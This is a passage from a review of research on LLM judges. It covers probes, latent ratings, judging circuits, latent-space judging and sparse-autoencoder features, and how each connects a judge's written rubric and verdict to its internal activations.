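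The LLMBar probes are better described as finding information about which answer people consider better. LLMBar tests instruction following, so much of that information is probably factual, such as whether an answer does what the user asked. The judge's own preference depends on how it weighs such facts against length, tone and other qualities. Applying a probe trained on LLMBar to RewardBench 2 also lowered accuracy by 0.29, which would be surprising if the probe had found a general preference.

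Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, tried to find a judge's assessment without human labels. They made two copies of a prompt, one ending with a statement that Choice 1 was the better answer and the other with a statement that Choice 2 was. Subtracting one copy's activations from the other's cancels most of what the two prompts share. The team then removed the average difference, which comes largely from the words "1" and "2", and found the direction in which the remaining differences varied most. They expected this direction to separate statements that fit the model's own assessment from those that do not.

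These unsupervised probes agreed with the reference labels better than prompted verdicts did in all but one test, across four families of models. They also transferred well. In Llama 3.1 70B, a direction learned from news summaries identified the sensible endings of short stories with an F1 score of 0.99 out of 1, while a probe trained on labeled summaries scored 0.87. The unsupervised directions from different datasets were mostly similar, while the supervised ones were nearly unrelated. These results are better evidence that the model has a general signal of its own. But the method doesn't determine which end of the direction means "better", so researchers still need some labels to interpret it.

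Maiya and colleagues also tested whether the judges use the probe's direction to reach their verdicts. They removed it from the last token's activations at every layer and asked for verdicts again. The judges' F1 scores changed by between −0.01 and 0.03, which suggests that the judges did not need that direction, though other directions may carry the same information. The probes also read the activations after the prompt had named a choice, so they may detect the model's reaction to the named choice instead of the assessment that leads to a verdict.

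To study a model's own preferences, a researcher can train the probe on the model's choices. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences* had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B repeatedly choose between two tasks, scored each task from these choices, and trained a probe to predict the scores from the model's activations as it read each task. The study then tested whether steering along the probe's direction changed the model's choices. For a judge, the equivalent labels would be its unaided verdicts. Even with the same activations, a probe trained on the pasta judge's verdicts might detect length where one trained on human labels detected correctness.

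### Information lost in the score

Some of the information missing from a verdict is available from the judge's output probabilities, without a probe. Suppose a judge scores two answers from 1 to 10. For the first, it gives 8 a probability of 0.6 and 9 a probability of 0.4. For the second, it gives 8 a probability of 0.6 and 7 a probability of 0.4. If the software outputs the most probable number, both answers score 8. Weighting each number by its probability gives 8.4 and 7.6, so the judge favors the first answer.

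Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, found that such ties are common. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B scored the preferred answer higher in 50.1% of pairs and gave both answers the same score in 42.5%. Scores also varied when the researchers ran the same judge ten times with moderately random sampling. Even the most consistent of the 12 judges gave its most frequent score only 70% to 80% of the time.

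They compared three alternatives, which they call latent ratings. The first is the weighted average just described, and the second is the probability of "yes" when the prompt asks whether an answer is good. These two raised average accuracy on pairs by up to 5 percentage points. The third is a probe, which helped most when a judge's output probabilities were a poor guide to quality, as with Qwen3 14B under weighted scoring. So a judge can have a preference that does not appear in its score, possibly only because of rounding. It would help researchers comparing a rubric with a judge's choices to record these probabilities, because a near-tie is weak evidence of a preference.

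### One assessment, several output formats

Asking for the verdict in a different form can also change it. In an example from *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

Feldhus and colleagues looked for the cause in five open models by tracing circuits, which are small sets of connections that produce a particular behavior. They traced one circuit for ratings and another for labels such as yes or no. They call the connections shared by both circuits the latent evaluator and the rest task formatters. They argue that the latent evaluator produces a stable assessment, which the formatters sometimes convert badly into words or numbers.

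In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, 200 or fewer connections were enough to recover nearly all of the difference between a high and a low rating. Switching off the latent evaluator destroyed the models' ability to judge. In four of the five models, switching it off generally damaged factual knowledge less than switching off an equal number of random components, but the damage could still be severe. Qwen2.5-7B's score on clinical knowledge questions fell from 78% to 48% without the evaluator, and to about 20% after random removals.

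For a more direct test, they copied the latent evaluator's activations from a prompt that produced a top rating into a prompt that would normally produce a negative label. If both formats relied on the same assessment, the label should have become positive. The table shows how often it did.

| Model | Similarity of sentences | Whether one sentence implies another | Quality of chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|---|
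| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1% | 4.0% | 41.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Not reported | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 50.0% | 3.7% | 7.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 96.8% | 0.7% | 5.3% |

The explanation works very well for Qwen2.5-7B and much less well for the others. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the formatters and note that adjusting a single direction in the same components still changed the output. They acknowledge that the latent evaluator's pattern may also depend on the format in those cases. For chatbot answers, the task most like ordinary judging, the figures for Llama and the two Gemma models come from at most 26 pairs each. It is therefore still unclear, for most of these models, whether a rating and a yes-or-no verdict express the same underlying preference.

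### Judging without a written assessment

If the information that decides a verdict is in the activations, a judge may not need to write out its assessment. In *Judging in Latent Space*, Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge, LatentGRM, that replaces the written assessment with a series of internal states. The rubric stays in the prompt as text. An ordinary judge of this type reads the rubric, writes several hundred tokens about how each answer meets each criterion, and then gives its verdict. LatentGRM produces about a tenth as many steps. Each step is a weighted mixture of the model's internal codes for several tokens, so it doesn't correspond to any one word.

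The team trained LatentGRM to compress written assessments into states, each covering about eight tokens, and then to generate the states itself. When each judge took a majority vote over five attempts, the 8-billion-parameter version averaged 69.0% across eight sets of answer pairs, compared with 68.1% for a judge trained to write its assessments. It was also about six to seven times as fast on the four sets where the team measured speed.

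Yuan and colleagues also trained a judge that gives its verdict immediately, without a written or compressed assessment. The table shows average accuracy on the four sets where they tested all three judges.

| Judge | Steps before the verdict | One attempt | Vote of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes an assessment | 582 to 721 | 67.4% | 72.1% |
| Compresses the assessment | 64 to 79 | 70.4% | 73.5% |
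| Gives only a verdict | None | 69.8% | 71.8% |

The judge that wrote nothing was more accurate on a single attempt than the one that wrote its assessments, and 0.3 points less accurate with five attempts. The intermediate steps helped most on the hard chat questions, where the immediate judge scored 67.4%, the writing judge 70.5% and LatentGRM 73.0%. Evidently, the judge did not need to write an assessment for most of these verdicts when it was in use.

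Written assessments mattered more in training, since LatentGRM learned its internal states from them. The experiment also can't show whether a written rubric is necessary, because all three judges had one in their prompts. The writing judge may still depend on what it writes, even though a different model can reach similar verdicts without those words.

Replacing words with internal states makes a judge harder to audit, so Yuan and colleagues trained an interpreter to turn the states back into text. It recovered whether each criterion was met, unmet or partly met with an average F1 score of 98.9%, compared with 40.2% for a version that saw only the prompt. However, the states in this test came from an encoder that had read the written assessment, so the result shows that the compressed states preserve enough of the text to rebuild it. The interpreter may not be as accurate on states that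 LatentGRM generates itself, which have no original text to check against.

### Tying a written criterion to an internal feature

Suppose the pasta judge writes that it values correctness, and a researcher finds a feature in its activations that might represent this criterion. If it does, the feature should respond when she plants an error in an answer, but not when she pads the answer or changes its tone. Weakening the feature should make the judge less likely to choose the correct answer when two answers differ only in correctness, but should have little effect on its choices between answers that differ only in length. An equally large change in a random direction should affect neither kind of choice.

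This would link the feature to the verdict. To link it to the rubric as well, she would have to weaken the feature while the judge wrote its criteria and see whether the judge gave correctness less weight. Causal bypassing is a risk, because the feature might simply make the word "correctness" more likely. A better test would weaken the feature by several amounts and check whether the judge's reported weight for correctness fell along with the weight fitted to its choices.

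In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 score 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. They then used sparse autoencoders to break the models' activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and looked for features that were more active on summaries experts had rated high or low.

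A late layer contained between 42 and 87 such features for each criterion. Testing about 150 active features, the number tested for Gemma, should produce only about seven by chance. Each criterion had its own set of features, so the judges did not represent quality as a single impression. In most cases, more of the features responded to bad summaries than to good ones. For Gemma's consistency scores, 66 features indicated low ratings and 21 indicated high ones.

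Probes on these features usually agreed with the experts more than the judges' scores did. For Gemma, agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) rose from 0.50 to 0.68 on coherence but fell from 0.64 to 0.56 on consistency. These judges scored single summaries against a rubric, so activations can help in that setting, contrary to what the Indian-language tests suggested.

The largest change was on fluency, where agreement with the experts rose from −0.42 for Gemma's scores to 0.56 for the probe. The rubric in the prompt required fluent summaries to have no formatting problems, and all the summaries were in lowercase. Haldar and colleagues acknowledge that their rubric may have contributed to the disagreement. Gemma may have been following the written criterion more literally than the experts did, while the probe learned the experts' version of fluency. The gap therefore may not mean that Gemma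 recognized fluent writing and failed to report it.

The features also have no clear connection to the words of the rubric. The automatic descriptions the team looked up for Gemma's features referred to numbers and code, not coherence or any other criterion. The descriptions may be poor, or the features may represent something that merely accompanies quality in these summaries. The team used expert ratings to select the features, so even a well-described set might show what experts value instead of what the judge uses. The study also didn't test whether changing a feature changes the score.

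*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a different study from the one by Zheng and colleagues, reversed the meaning of a written criterion while keeping the medical conversations and answers the same. A judge that followed the criterion should have reversed its verdict, but Gemma did so in only 16.8% of cases and Llama in 32.2%. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, so some of them may have been faulty. But if a criterion was correctly reversed and the verdict stayed the same, no internal representation of that criterion can have decided the verdict.

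Yuan and colleagues found a much stronger response and traced part of it inside the model. They rewrote one criterion in the rubric to favor a particular answer. For a question about who created Superman, for example, they replaced a criterion asking for brevity with one asking for extra detail. Across 398 pairs, such changes shifted LatentGRM's preference toward the favored answer by an average of 4.58 on the log-odds scale used for fitted weights. Rewording a criterion without changing its meaning had a much smaller effect.

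They then restored the original rubric and inserted the internal states that LatentGRM had produced under the altered one. The preference still shifted by 2.75, enough to turn an even choice into a 94% preference. The internal states therefore carried the criterion's effect even though its words were no longer in the prompt. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a causal link between a written criterion and a judge's internal processing. However, it tested a whole series of states rather than a single feature, and LatentGRM did not write the rubric.
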